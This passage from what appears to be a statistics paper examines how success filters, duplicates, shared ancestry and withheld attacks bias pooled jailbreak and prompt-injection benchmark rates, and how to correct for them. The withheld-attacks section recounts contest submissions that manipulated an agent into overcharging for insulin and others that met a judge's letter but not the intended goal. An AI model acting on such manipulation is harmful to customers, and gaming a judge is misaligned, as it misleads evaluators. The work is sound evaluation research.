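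The confidence interval for the random-effects mean describes uncertainty about the middle of the distribution. The usual formula gives 6% to 46%, and an adjustment for the uncertainty in τ² widens this to between 3% and 69%. Both intervals would shrink as the number of datasets grew, but the spread of the datasets themselves would remain.

### A bias that every dataset shares

None of these statistics can detect a bias that affects all the datasets equally. Suppose the true ASR on model A is 6%, and ten teams each filter attacks on A and publish 200 of them. When an evaluator reruns all 2,000 on A, each dataset has an expected rate of 66.7%. The pooled ASR will be close to that, about 60 percentage points too high, but its confidence interval will extend only about two points on either side, and I² will probably be near zero.

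The model for one dataset's result shows why. Let θ be the mean log odds for the attacks the evaluator wants to know about, and bⱼ the bias from the filter in dataset j. Then

yⱼ = θ + bⱼ + uⱼ + eⱼ,

where uⱼ is a real difference between the dataset's population of attacks and the others, and eⱼ is chance error. A random-effects mean estimates θ plus the average bias. Differences in bias between datasets increase τ², but the average bias leaves no trace in it. Adding datasets with the same bias only makes the wrong answer more precise.

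Averaging would remove the bias if some datasets overestimated the rate and others underestimated it by the same amount. Deeks and colleagues consider such symmetry unlikely in medicine. It is even less likely with success filters, because they cannot lower the expected rate on a source model and usually raise it on other models.

Random-effects weights can make the bias worse, because they give small datasets relatively more influence and strict filters tend to produce small datasets. Suppose a target model has an ASR of 6% on an unfiltered dataset of 10,000 attacks and 60% on each of two filtered datasets of 100. The common-effect mean is about 8%, but the random-effects mean is 34%, because it gives the three datasets almost equal weight.

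Comparing two models within each dataset removes some of the variation in difficulty, but the mix of sources still affects the combined result. The odds of success on A are 13 times those on B for attacks filtered on A, and one-thirteenth for attacks filtered on B. A random-effects average of one dataset of each kind correctly gives an odds ratio of 1. With three datasets filtered on A and one on B, all the same size, it gives 3.6. The number of datasets from each source therefore biases the ranking, much as the number of attacks did in the simple pool.

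### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression tries to explain why datasets disagree by relating their results to their characteristics. It replaces the single mean with a regression equation,

yⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + β₂x₂ⱼ + … + uⱼ + eⱼ,

where each x records a characteristic of dataset j and uⱼ is the remaining variation between datasets. For red-team data, obvious candidates are the type of filter, the source model, the year of collection and the judge. A coefficient of 0.7 for filtered datasets, for example, would mean that the odds of success are about twice as high on them as on unfiltered ones with the same values for the other characteristics.

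Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and suggest at least ten for each characteristic. Testing the four candidate characteristics would therefore require at least 40 datasets. In practice it would require many more, because source model is a categorical variable, and 13 source models require 12 coefficients. JailbreakDB's 48 sources would meet the minimum only if each recorded all four characteristics.

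A regression on only a few datasets can establish little, as the four-dataset example shows. Suppose the datasets with ASRs of 5% and 10% are unfiltered and the other two are filtered. With equal weights, the odds of success are about 9.5 times as high on the filtered datasets. But the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.6 to 150, so there could be no effect or a very large one.

Collecting more datasets does not help if their characteristics always occur together. A team normally uses one filter and one judge at a time, often with one source model. If every filtered dataset also used a lenient judge, a regression could not show which of the two raised the rate. This is confounding, and the usual remedy in medicine is to look for studies in which those characteristics occur separately.

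The effect of a characteristic, such as the choice of judge, may also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three models with several judges. The average ASR was 68.3% with a judge that searched for refusal phrases and 26.8% with a language model that followed written criteria. For attacks translated into rarely used languages, the rates were 96.0% and 2.7%. A regression that turned the average difference into a single correction for the judge would lower the 96.0% only to about 80%, which is still far too high.

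Datasets can also differ widely within a broad attack type. When Fomin trained a detector with each dataset held out in turn, it recognised 91% of AdvBench's requests but only 43% of HarmBench's, though both consist of direct harmful requests. Detection rates differed more within attack types than between them. These are detection rates rather than attack success rates, but they suggest that a regression on attack type alone would leave much of the disagreement between datasets unexplained.

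### Crossing prompts with judges

An experiment can separate the effects of prompts and scoring methods, which vary together in published results. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method from five safety benchmarks. They scored the same responses with all five methods, so differences between the methods' scores could not come from differences in the responses.

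In their original forms, ForbiddenQuestions classed 97% of responses as unsafe and JailbreakBench classed about 20%. The experiment showed that the scoring method caused most of this difference. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the other four benchmarks' scoring methods gave rates between about 12% and 45%. A meta-regression on the five original results could not have shown this, because each set of prompts came with its own scoring method.

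Changing the scoring method moved the measured rates more than changing the prompts, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. This pattern held for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample is small. Models at the extremes kept similar ranks across the combinations, while those in the middle moved more, and one model adapted for finance spanned nine places.

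The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. Two datasets that rank models differently on privacy may be measuring different things under the same label, so a combined privacy score could be misleading even if the same judge is used for both.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well an average over several benchmarks would reflect lasting differences between models. Its measure, a generalizability coefficient, is 1 if the average reflects only such differences and 0 if it reflects none. For four benchmarks the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the random variation came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Tripling the number of benchmarks and doubling the number of scaffolds (the software around a model) would raise the estimate to only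 0.51. These results give little reason to trust a combined safety score, though the interval is too wide to show that such a score is useless.

### Duplicates within a dataset

The formulas so far assume that every attack provides separate evidence. If several attacks are near-copies that succeed or fail together, the real uncertainty is larger. Let the pool have N attacks in groups of near-copies, with m_g attacks in group g, and let ρ be the correlation between outcomes within a group. Confidence intervals that ignore the copying are too narrow by a factor of

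√[1 + ρ(Σ m_g² / N − 1)].

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has a set of 200 harmful queries. At a similarity of 0.8, 38 of them are redundant, which leaves 162 distinct queries. *FUSE* concludes that intervals treating all 200 as independent are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor is too small if the copies behave identically and all 200 queries remain in the average. The duplicates are concentrated in a few groups, including one of 12 and one of nine, and large groups affect the variance disproportionately. With ρ = 1, the formula gives a factor of 1.56, equivalent to 82 independent queries. Keeping one query from each group would therefore give a more precise estimate than keeping all 200.

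*FUSE* also states that duplicates do not change the expected average, which is true when copying is unrelated to success. In red-team datasets, people often copy attacks that work, so duplicates can raise the measured success rate as well as narrow the interval.

AdvBench seems to have far more duplication than this. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared AdvBench's 520 requests with one another and found that more than 45% were nearly identical (a similarity of 0.95 or more) to at least one other. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much more varied, with 16% of its requests duplicated at the looser threshold.

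These figures do not measure how many independent requests AdvBench contains, since two similarly worded requests can have different goals. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid near-duplicates. If the full set of 520 carried no more information than those 50, intervals based on all 520 would be too narrow by a factor of 3.2.

### Shared ancestry between datasets

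Copying also links datasets that look separate. Golchin and Wetter identify StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench as derivatives of AdvBench or HarmBench. A pool of all six would have fewer than six independent sources, but an unweighted average would count each dataset as independent.

How much overlap researchers find between datasets depends on how they look for it, and searches for exact copies find little. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) merged 1,973 prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench and StrongREJECT, and had 1,946 left after removing duplicates. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in a pool of 18 datasets were exact copies across datasets, but all of them were harmless.

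Looser comparisons find more overlap. *TAP* (2026) compared the 313 StrongREJECT prompts with a pooled training set of unsafe prompts, using shared words and word pairs, and found that 26 (about 8%) had a similarity of at least 0.8. *ExpGuard* (2026) compared the meanings of prompts instead. Its own dataset overlapped by 5.1% with WildGuardMix, 5.7% with SALAD-Bench and 18.6% with BeaverTails. The overlap with BeaverTails was larger because both datasets drew on an older collection, HH-RLHF.

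Prompts with different wording may still come from a common source. *REACT* (2026) used only 273 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts for its main test because the other 40 were not independent of the sources of its training material. A check for exact copies then found that two of the 273 also appeared in another test set derived from SORRY-Bench. As *REACT* acknowledges, such a check cannot rule out near-duplicates. Anyone pooling datasets therefore needs to trace where prompts came from as well as compare their text.

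Goals shared between datasets increase the true uncertainty of a pooled rate, just as duplicates within one dataset do. Suppose two datasets of 100 goals have 50 in common, and a model's result on each shared goal is the same in both. The pool has 150 different goals but only as much information as 133 independent ones, because the 50 shared goals count twice. A confidence interval that treats all 200 results as independent is too narrow by a factor of 1.22.

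Overlap between datasets also distorts heterogeneity statistics. Two datasets with many goals in common tend to give similar rates, which lowers τ² and makes the prediction interval too narrow, because their agreement is weak evidence of what an unrelated dataset would show. Copies can shift the average as well. If two teams each republish the dataset with an ASR of 55% under a new name, the unweighted average rises from 25% for the four original datasets to 35% for all six, without any new evidence.

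Resampling can produce more realistic intervals if it keeps related attacks together. *SoK* estimated its uncertainty by drawing 100 prompts with replacement from its set of 100 and repeating this 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's results across models and attack methods together. For a pooled corpus, the unit drawn should be a whole family of copied or adapted attacks, including members from different datasets. The resulting interval would still apply only to the datasets in the pool. To allow for variation between unrelated datasets, the analyst would also have to resample groups of datasets with a common origin, and most pools probably have too few such groups for a stable result.

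## Withheld attacks and publication-bias methods

A pooled corpus can include only attacks that teams have chosen to publish. For several large benchmarks, teams kept attacks because they worked, then withheld the strongest because publishing them seemed risky. These two filters often had opposing effects on the corpus. Medical researchers have methods for estimating how unpublished results affect an average, but they designed those methods for missing studies. A red-team corpus is also missing failed attempts and withheld attacks.

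### Three cautious releases

Bazinska and colleagues withheld all 210 attacks in their b3 benchmark and published a weaker set. The withheld attacks average 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the public ones. The team also published its code and the ten simulated applications, so outsiders can run the test, but only with the weaker attacks or ones they write themselves.

How much withholding the best attacks lowers the public set's average depends on the set's size. If the set contained all 10,725 of the other successful attacks from the game, adding the 210 withheld attacks would raise its average only from 0.18 to 0.19. If it contained only 210 attacks, adding the withheld ones would double its average to 0.37. Withholding the best attacks matters most to someone who wants to know what a skilled attacker could achieve.

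The 95 attacks that the Arena team published had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, the success filter raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 8.5% to 45%, but the publication filter lowered it to 0% in the team's tests.

Dziemian and colleagues also published the software for running the Arena tests, without the attacks, and offered to run the full benchmark for others on request. Only two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the complete contest data.

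The plans for the Agent Red Teaming benchmark are less clear. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* announces the benchmark's release but also describes a plan to publish the "test cases" and keep a private leaderboard, with new attacks from future contests. Both statements can be true if "test cases" means the 44 scenarios and their success criteria, and the 4,700 attacks stay private.

### Reasons for withholding and what outsiders lose

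All three teams withheld attacks to prevent misuse, and the b3 and Agent Red Teaming teams also wanted to stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks. Bazinska and colleagues argue that the b3 attacks are closely tied to particular applications and lose much of their strength when adapted to new ones. This makes overfitting the stronger reason for withholding b3. Misuse is a more serious concern for the Arena attacks because they include a large family of near-copies that worked across many scenarios and models.

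Before publishing the weaker b3 attacks, Bazinska and colleagues gave the affected providers a chance to patch their models. The public attacks may therefore succeed less often on patched models than their average of 0.18 implies.

Outside researchers cannot check attacks that are withheld. The Agent Red Teaming organisers read some of the successful submissions and found several that satisfied the automated judges without achieving the intended goal. In one scenario, the goal was to make the agent write in French, which its operator had forbidden, and a participant got it to repeat a single borrowed word 100 times. In another, the goal was to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant first persuaded it that the product was ten times as concentrated as usual. The organisers wrote a stricter judge with rules against such tricks. Without the attacks and responses, nobody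 else can tell how many such submissions remain among the 4,700.

Outsiders also cannot check a private dataset for near-copies or trace shared ancestry among its attacks. Most cannot repeat published results that depend on such a dataset, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in its Arena set. If the original team offers to run the benchmark on request, others can have new models tested, but the team still chooses the attacks and judges the results.

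### Three levels of missing data

Withheld attacks are only one kind of missing data. The three kinds differ in whether anyone knows how much is missing.

| What is missing | Example | Who knows the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts within a dataset | The 262,940 Arena attempts without a confirmed success | The team, if it kept its logs |
| Attacks withheld from a dataset | The 210 best attacks in b3 | The team |
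| Whole studies or attack methods | A method that its inventors abandoned because it rarely worked | Nobody |

Evidence about the third kind is indirect. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates when they rebuilt attacks for the MLCommons benchmark. Selective reporting would have this effect, since researchers who try many settings and publish the best one will tend to overstate its success. But Maple and colleagues point out that studies define success differently, so a method could do worse in their tests even if its inventors had reported every result.

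### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Most methods for detecting missing studies start with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its size or precision. Results from small studies vary more by chance, so they should spread widely at the bottom of the plot, while results from large studies cluster near the top. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one side of the funnel will be thin at the bottom.

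Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, turned this idea into a regression. For study j, let yⱼ be the log odds ratio, which compares treated and untreated patients, and SEⱼ its standard error. The regression is

yⱼ / SEⱼ = a + b × (1 / SEⱼ).

The slope b estimates the treatment effect, and the intercept a measures asymmetry. If small and large studies have the same average effect, a should be close to zero. Because the test often misses real asymmetry, Egger and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

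They tried the test on eight meta-analyses for which a large trial of the same treatment had appeared later. Four of the meta-analyses agreed with the large trial and four had found a greater benefit. None of the four that agreed had significant asymmetry, but three of the four that disagreed did. The fourth, on aspirin for preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had only six trials and became asymmetric when they added nine later ones. These results are encouraging, but eight cases are too few to establish how reliable the test is.

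The test has low power when there are few studies. In simulations with moderate bias, *Publication and related bias in meta-analysis* found that the test detected the bias in 13.7% of meta-analyses with five trials and 51.6% of those with 30. Copas and Lozada, in *Asymptotic Approximations for the Radial Plot in Meta Analysis*, explain that the test also gives false alarms more often than its threshold implies, because chance affects both quantities in the regression and standard least squares does not allow for this. Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated judging the plot by eye and also found frequent false alarms and low power unless the number of studies was very large.

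Even real asymmetry can have causes other than missing studies. Egger and colleagues list several, including poor methods in small trials, real differences between patients and the choice of effect measure.

### Trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE

Trim-and-fill is meant to estimate what the average would be if the funnel were complete. Duval and Tweedie (2000), in *Trim and fill*, use the ranks of the results to estimate how many studies are missing. As *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* describes the procedure, the analyst removes the most extreme studies that have no counterpart on the other side of the funnel, recalculates the average, and puts the removed studies back. The analyst then adds a mirror image of each on the opposite side and uses the enlarged set to calculate the uncertainty.

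Trim-and-fill assumes that the funnel plot would be symmetric if no studies were missing. *High-frequency oscillations in epilepsy and surgical outcome*, a meta-analysis of studies with widely varying results, shows how this assumption can fail. For one type of brain activity, the method added only studies with positive results, which are the least likely to go unpublished. The documentation for metafor, a statistics package for meta-analysis, advises using trim-and-fill to test how sensitive a result is to one kind of selection, rather than to obtain a more valid estimate.

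PET-PEESE instead estimates what a study with no sampling error would have found. Stanley and Doucouliagos, in *Meta-Regression Approximations to Reduce Publication Selection Bias*, start from the average of a truncated distribution, meaning one from which the results below some cutoff are missing. If the true effect is zero and only significant results appear, their average exaggeration is proportional to the standard error. If the true effect is large, precise studies are nearly all significant and have little bias, so the exaggeration grows slowly at first and then faster. This leads to two regressions:

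PET: yⱼ = β₀ + β₁SEⱼ + eⱼ

PEESE: yⱼ = β₀ + β₁SEⱼ² + eⱼ

PET and PEESE both give more weight to precise studies, and β₀ is the corrected effect. PET is another form of Egger's regression. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* explains that the analyst uses the PEESE estimate if a one-sided PET test finds an effect significantly above zero at the 10% level, and the PET estimate otherwise. The paper also credits PET-PEESE with anticipating the well-known failure to replicate ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use.

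Corrections for publication bias can produce very different estimates. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* applied several to research on whether subtle cues influence behaviour. The uncorrected average effect was 0.64 standard deviations. Trim-and-fill reduced it to 0.40, PET-PEESE to 0.03 and PET to −0.71. A selection model, which estimates how results affect the chance of publication, gave 0.30. Only PET and the selection model passed the paper's test for acceptable false-positive rates, yet their estimates had opposite signs.

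### Why funnel methods fail for success rates

Funnel methods can also mislead when the result is a proportion, such as a death rate or an ASR. *In meta-analyses of proportion studies* (Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations of rare outcomes in which plots of log odds against precision were asymmetric even though no study was missing.

The standard error of log odds depends on the rate itself. Suppose two datasets of 200 attacks both have a true ASR of 5%, and by chance one gives 3% and the other 7%. Their standard errors are 0.41 and 0.28, so the lower result looks less precise even though the datasets are the same size. When successes are rare, low results therefore fall towards the bottom of the funnel plot and make it lopsided.

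The four equal-sized datasets from the earlier meta-analysis example, with ASRs from 5% to 55%, show how serious the error can be. Egger's test gives an intercept of −17.6 and a p-value of 0.08, which passes the usual threshold for asymmetry. PET estimates a corrected ASR of 91% and PEESE estimates 62%, both higher than any of the four observed rates. The selection rule would choose 62%, but it makes little sense here. Zero log odds means an ASR of 50%, so the rule tests whether more than half the attacks succeed rather than whether they have any effect.

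Hunter and colleagues recommend plotting log odds against study size, which removes the asymmetry. In this example, all four datasets would lie on a horizontal line, and the plot would correctly provide no evidence about missing studies.

But a red-team dataset's size is a poor predictor of whether it will be published. Large medical trials are expensive and hard to abandon quietly, whereas templates can turn 200 attacks into 20,000 with little effort. Strict success filters also tend to produce small datasets with high success rates. Filtering could therefore make a funnel plot asymmetric even if every team had published its dataset. Trim-and-fill would then add small datasets with low success rates that no team had collected.

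Differences between judges can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each undisguised request and found an ASR of 100% with a keyword search but 50% with a language model as judge. If teams use keyword search, which takes little compute, for large datasets and a stricter judge for small ones, ASR will vary with dataset size for reasons unrelated to publication.

Finally, it is hard to decide which results researchers would want to hide. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* advises against using funnel plots and Egger's test for proportions, partly because nobody has defined a "positive" proportion. In red teaming, researchers who propose an attack want a high ASR, while those who propose a defence want a low one. A collection that includes both kinds of study could therefore be missing both low and high ASRs.

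### Selection models

Selection models represent the publication process directly. *Correcting for publication bias in a meta-analysis* divides them into two parts. One describes the results that studies would produce without publication bias, and the other describes how a result affects its chance of appearing. If f(y) is the distribution of all results and w(y) is the chance that a result y appears, the distribution of published results is

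f*(y) = w(y) f(y) / ∫ w(u) f(u) du.

*A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size in the Presence of Publication Bias* (Vevea and Hedges, 1995) presents a model in which a study's chance of publication depends on its one-tailed p-value. The model estimates the selection and the corrected effect together by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the published results most probable. It also provides a test for publication bias. A common simple version has three unknowns: the average effect, the variation between studies, and the chance that a non-significant result appears relative to a significant one.

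*Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* warns that such models often correct too little on real data. They do well in simulations partly because the simulated studies follow the models' assumptions, including a constant chance of publication within each range of p-values.

P-values are also a poor basis for modelling selection in red teaming. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed recent papers that measure jailbreaks by ASR and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to examine variation in ASR. Authors and reviewers seem more likely to care whether a method has a high ASR or beats earlier methods than whether its p-value is low. A selection model for red teaming could use those criteria instead, but someone would first have to show that they influence publication.

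The Copas model, another member of this family, makes publication depend on both the size of a study and its result. A study appears if

a + c/SE + δ > 0,

where a sets the general chance of publication, c determines how much precision helps, and δ is a random term. If δ is correlated with the study's chance error, small studies will appear mostly when luck has exaggerated their results. Published studies contain little information about a and c, so analysts usually try a range of values and report how much the average changes. For red-team data the model has the same weakness as a funnel plot, because it relies on the standard error.

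Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, propose two ways to estimate the chance of publication from data. One compares studies of different precision, and the other compares published studies with systematic replications. Once the chances are known, their method adjusts each published result so that it is equally likely to be above or below the truth.

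The replication approach is more promising for red teaming because evaluations are easy to repeat. Suppose evaluations of one attack method sometimes give 60% and sometimes 20%. Without selective publication, an original result of 60% followed by a replication of 20% should be as common as the reverse. If researchers replicate every published evaluation and find 40 pairs in the first order and 10 in the reverse, a 60% result is four times as likely to be published as a 20% result.

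This comparison requires the original and the replication to use the same target model, judge and number of attempts. The MLCommons work does not meet this condition because Maple and colleagues changed the judging and selected the settings with the highest success rates.

### Eleven published evaluations out of twenty

An example shows what a selection model can recover. Suppose researchers carry out 20 evaluations of equal size. Eight have an average ASR of 60%, and all eight appear. The other twelve average 20%, and only a quarter of them, three, appear. If those three also average 20%, the published mean is

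(8 × 60% + 3 × 20%) / 11 = 49%.

The mean of all 20 is 36%. To recover it, an analyst can weight each published evaluation by the inverse of its chance of publication. The eight high results have a weight of 1 and the three low results a weight of 4, because each stands for itself and three missing ones:

(8 × 1 × 60% + 3 × 4 × 20%) / (8 × 1 + 3 × 4) = 36%.

The estimate depends on knowing that a quarter of the low results appeared. It is 43% if the analyst assumes half and 28% if the analyst assumes a tenth. Even with the correct weight of 4, chance affects the estimate, which would be 47% if only one low result had appeared and 31% if five had.

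Egger's test and trim-and-fill cannot make this correction because all 20 evaluations are the same size, so a plot of results against size would not show that nine are missing. If none of the low results had appeared, no weighting could recover the mean, because there would be none to weight.

### Which methods fit which missing data

No selection model can estimate the attack success rate (ASR) from the outcomes in a dataset that keeps only successful attempts. Every recorded outcome is a success whether the true ASR is 1% or 90%, so the outcomes are equally probable under any ASR above zero.

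Repeated attempts provide more information, but usually not enough to correct the bias. Suppose a team tries each of the 1,000 attacks from the earlier example ten times on model A, keeps those that succeed at least once, and publishes all ten outcomes for each. An analyst could use these outcomes to estimate how many attacks of similar strength had failed all ten times by chance, which in this example is fewer than one. But the published data would contain no information about the 900 attacks that never work on A, so the estimated ASR would stay near 60% when the true rate is 6%.

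Withheld attacks need a different solution, because the team that withheld them knows what it left out. Bazinska and colleagues have reported the average strength of b3's withheld attacks, so an analyst doesn't need to estimate it from the shape of a funnel plot. With the number of public attacks and their average score, the analyst could combine the two groups exactly. This works only for models the team has tested. To include a newer model, the team would have to run the withheld attacks on it.

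Publication-bias methods do fit the third kind of missing data, whole studies that never appeared. Selection models are the best candidates because they can use any feature that affects publication, not only dataset size. They still need a reasonable number of comparable evaluations, and those evaluations may have other faults. If every published dataset contains only successes, a perfect correction for missing studies would recover the average rate across all filtered datasets, published and unpublished, which could still be far above the rate for unfiltered attacks.

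### The direction of the combined bias

Cautious release may or may not cancel the effect of a success filter, as the example with models A and B shows. Both models have a true ASR of 6%. The compilers keep attacks that succeed in one attempt on A, then test them on B and publish only the ones that fail every time.

| Release rule | ASR on A when rerun | ASR on B when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every attack kept for A | 66.7% | 13.3% |
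| Publish those that fail once on B | 70.8% | 9.2% |
| Publish those that fail twice on B | 73.9% | 6.1% |
| Publish those that fail three times on B | 76.1% | 3.9% |

B's measured rate is still too high with one test on B, happens to be almost exactly right with two, and is too low with three. With two tests, however, A's measured rate is about 12 times too high. Each additional test makes A look worse and B look better, so a rule that makes B's rate more accurate can also make the comparison between the models more misleading. The Arena's public set has the same problem.

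The b3 release differs because the team withheld attacks with high average scores across seven models. This should lower the public set's rate on most models. It is harder to say whether it lowers the rate below the average for everything players tried. Only 5.6% of their attacks passed the game's threshold for success, but the public set's average of 0.18 also includes partial scores from attacks below that threshold. Scoring a random sample of all 194,331 attacks on the same models would answer this.

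When a pool mixes datasets with opposite biases, the direction of the pooled bias can depend on their sizes. If 300 attacks come from a dataset that overstates a model's ASR by 20 percentage points and 100 from one that understates it by 10, the pooled rate is 12.5 points too high. If the two attack counts are swapped, it is 2.5 points too low.

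## Correcting the bias and recording what correction needs

An evaluator can remove some of these biases by running the attacks again. Removing others requires information that dataset compilers often discard, such as the number of failed attempts and each attack's chance of passing the filter.

### New runs and split samples

The simplest correction is to rerun the kept attacks and ignore the results used to select them. This needs only the attacks, the source model and a judge. In the earlier example of two equally vulnerable models, A and B, rerunning lowers A's rate on the attacks kept for A from 100% to 66.7%. That is still far above the true rate of 6%, because rerunning removes the luck in the original successes but not the effect of leaving out weak attacks.

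The method assumes that, for a given attack, the new result does not depend on the old one. It fails if the developer has changed the model in the meantime or if the judge repeats its mistakes.

Compilers who have already run every attack several times can split the results instead. With ten results per attack, they could use five to choose attacks and the other five to estimate how well the chosen attacks work. For b3, Bazinska and colleagues chose the best 210 attacks from one round of reruns, then appear to have scored the models on new runs, five for each attack and defence level.

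The same idea works for choosing an attack method, with the split made between goals. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a version called SIREN for people who search for the best prompt for a task. SIREN takes the shortlist from the search and repeatedly splits a separate set of test questions in two. It uses one part to weight the prompts, giving more weight to higher scores, and the other to measure their weighted average performance. It then averages over the splits and calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both selection and measurement. In tests with 11 open models, Zhang and colleagues found that reporting the winning prompt's own score could be too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether the search had helped.

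In red teaming, attack templates would replace prompts, and harmful goals would replace questions. Maple and colleagues made a single split of this kind when they chose settings on about 15 development prompts and applied them to 264 other requests. SIREN's guarantee covers only the shortlist, not templates that the search had already dropped. In its main experiments, a prompt that gets every question right has only 2.7 times the weight of one that gets every question wrong, so the result does not describe the best prompt alone. Any split also has to keep near-copies on the same side, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

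New runs are useful even to people who don't need the corrected rate. If m is the source model's success rate over all attempts and r is the rerun rate, the share of variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between attacks is

ρ = (r − m) / (1 − m).

For Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, m was 0.5% and r was at least 50%, so ρ is about one half or more. Most attacks on Opus therefore rarely worked, while a few worked fairly reliably. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmark is a capped sample and the contest attempts came from a different mix of scenarios.

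### Leaving out each model's own attacks

If the dataset names each attack's source model, an evaluator can score each model only on attacks whose source was another model. In the two-model example, A and B then both score 13.3%, the same as N, the equally robust model that nobody used as a source. The three models correctly tie, but their measured rate is still more than twice the true 6%.

This works in the example because the attacks kept for A are as strong as those kept for B. Suppose instead that experts attacked A while novices attacked B and C, and that the three models are equally robust. The experts' attacks work on other models 40% of the time and the novices' attacks 10% of the time. With equal numbers of attacks from each source, A scores 10% because it faces only the novices' attacks. B and C each score 25% because half of the attacks they face came from the experts.

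Researchers can solve this problem by comparing two models only on attacks that were kept for neither model. A and B would both score 10% on the attacks kept for C, and B and C would both score 40% on those kept for A. But each pair then has its own set of attacks, so the comparisons may not combine into a single ranking.

In the Arena benchmark, leaving out each model's own attacks would remove the 44 attacks that transferred best from Opus's score but keep them in every other model's. Those attacks make up 1.6% of the benchmark and add about one percentage point to the other models' rates, so the distortion would be small. It would be several times larger in a benchmark that gave every source equal weight.

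Leaving out a model's own attacks also assumes that the remaining sources don't especially resemble the model under test. An evaluator can leave out the whole model family, but TRAP showed that models from different developers can share weaknesses too. The source label must also record where an attack came from, not which models it beat. If compilers try every attack on both A and B, and an evaluator drops everything that beat B, the attacks left for B are those that beat A and failed on B. This second filter lowers B's rate on rerun from 13.3% to 9.2%.

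### Inverse-probability weighting

Weighting tries to undo the filter by letting each kept attack also stand for similar ones that the filter removed, as in the earlier example of unpublished evaluations. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. When the filter is one success in one attempt on A, attack i has a chance pᵢ of passing, where pᵢ is its success probability on A. If yᵢ is 1 when the attack succeeds on B and 0 when it fails, B's weighted rate is

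Σᵢ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 / pᵢ).

| Attacks kept for A | Number | Success probability on A | Weight of each | Total weight | Weighted successes on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only on A | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 | 0 |
| Work on both | 20 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 50 | 20 |

B's weighted rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. This is further from the true 6% than the unweighted 13.3%, but it is the correct rate for the 100 attacks that can work on A. Those attacks are 10% of the original 1,000, so they contribute 2 percentage points to B's overall rate. The other 4 points come from the 50 attacks that work only on B. These never pass a filter on A, so weighting the kept attacks cannot account for them.

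Weighting requires every member of the population to have some chance of inclusion, which is called the positivity condition. A success filter violates this condition by excluding every attack that cannot succeed against the source model. A's rate can still be corrected, because the missing attacks contribute no successes on A. The weighted successes on A add up to 60, and dividing by the 1,000 original attempts gives the correct 6%. Adding the attacks kept for B would correct B's rate in the same way, but it would not correct the rate of a new model with weaknesses that neither A nor B has.

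The weights are also hard to estimate, because a single success is little evidence of an attack's success probability. The evaluator can rerun each kept attack on A until it succeeds again and use the number of new attempts as its weight. An attack with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so these weights are right on average, though individual ones can be far off. If attackers had n tries at each attack, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the evaluator needs to know n.

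Compilers can satisfy the positivity condition by keeping only a random sample of failures. Suppose they keep all 60 attacks that succeeded on A and a random 94 of the 940 that failed. Running them all on B gives, on average, about 8 successes from the first group and 5.2 from the second. Each of the 94 has a weight of ten, so the estimate is (8 + 52) / 1,000, or 6%. With only 94 failures sampled, the 95% margin of error is more than four percentage points, but a larger sample would shrink it.

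Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, tested this kind of weighting on real models. They studied whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer. Some published analyses include only questions that the model answered correctly. This is another kind of success filter, and Pan and Pan derive the same covariance formula for its effect. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. One model, GLM-5.3, passed this check on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly.

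Pan and Pan then weighted the correct answers by the chance of a correct answer, estimated from the number of editable steps in the problem. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, because the number of steps captures only part of what makes a problem hard. Weighting a red-team dataset by visible features, such as the type of attack, would probably have the same limitation. Pan and Pan advise scoring every case, including wrong answers, whenever possible.

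### Models with attack and target effects

An evaluator with results for many attacks on many models can estimate the strength of both at once. Item response theory, which designers of school and university tests use to compare people who answered different questions, does this with the formula

P(model m resists attack j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)]).

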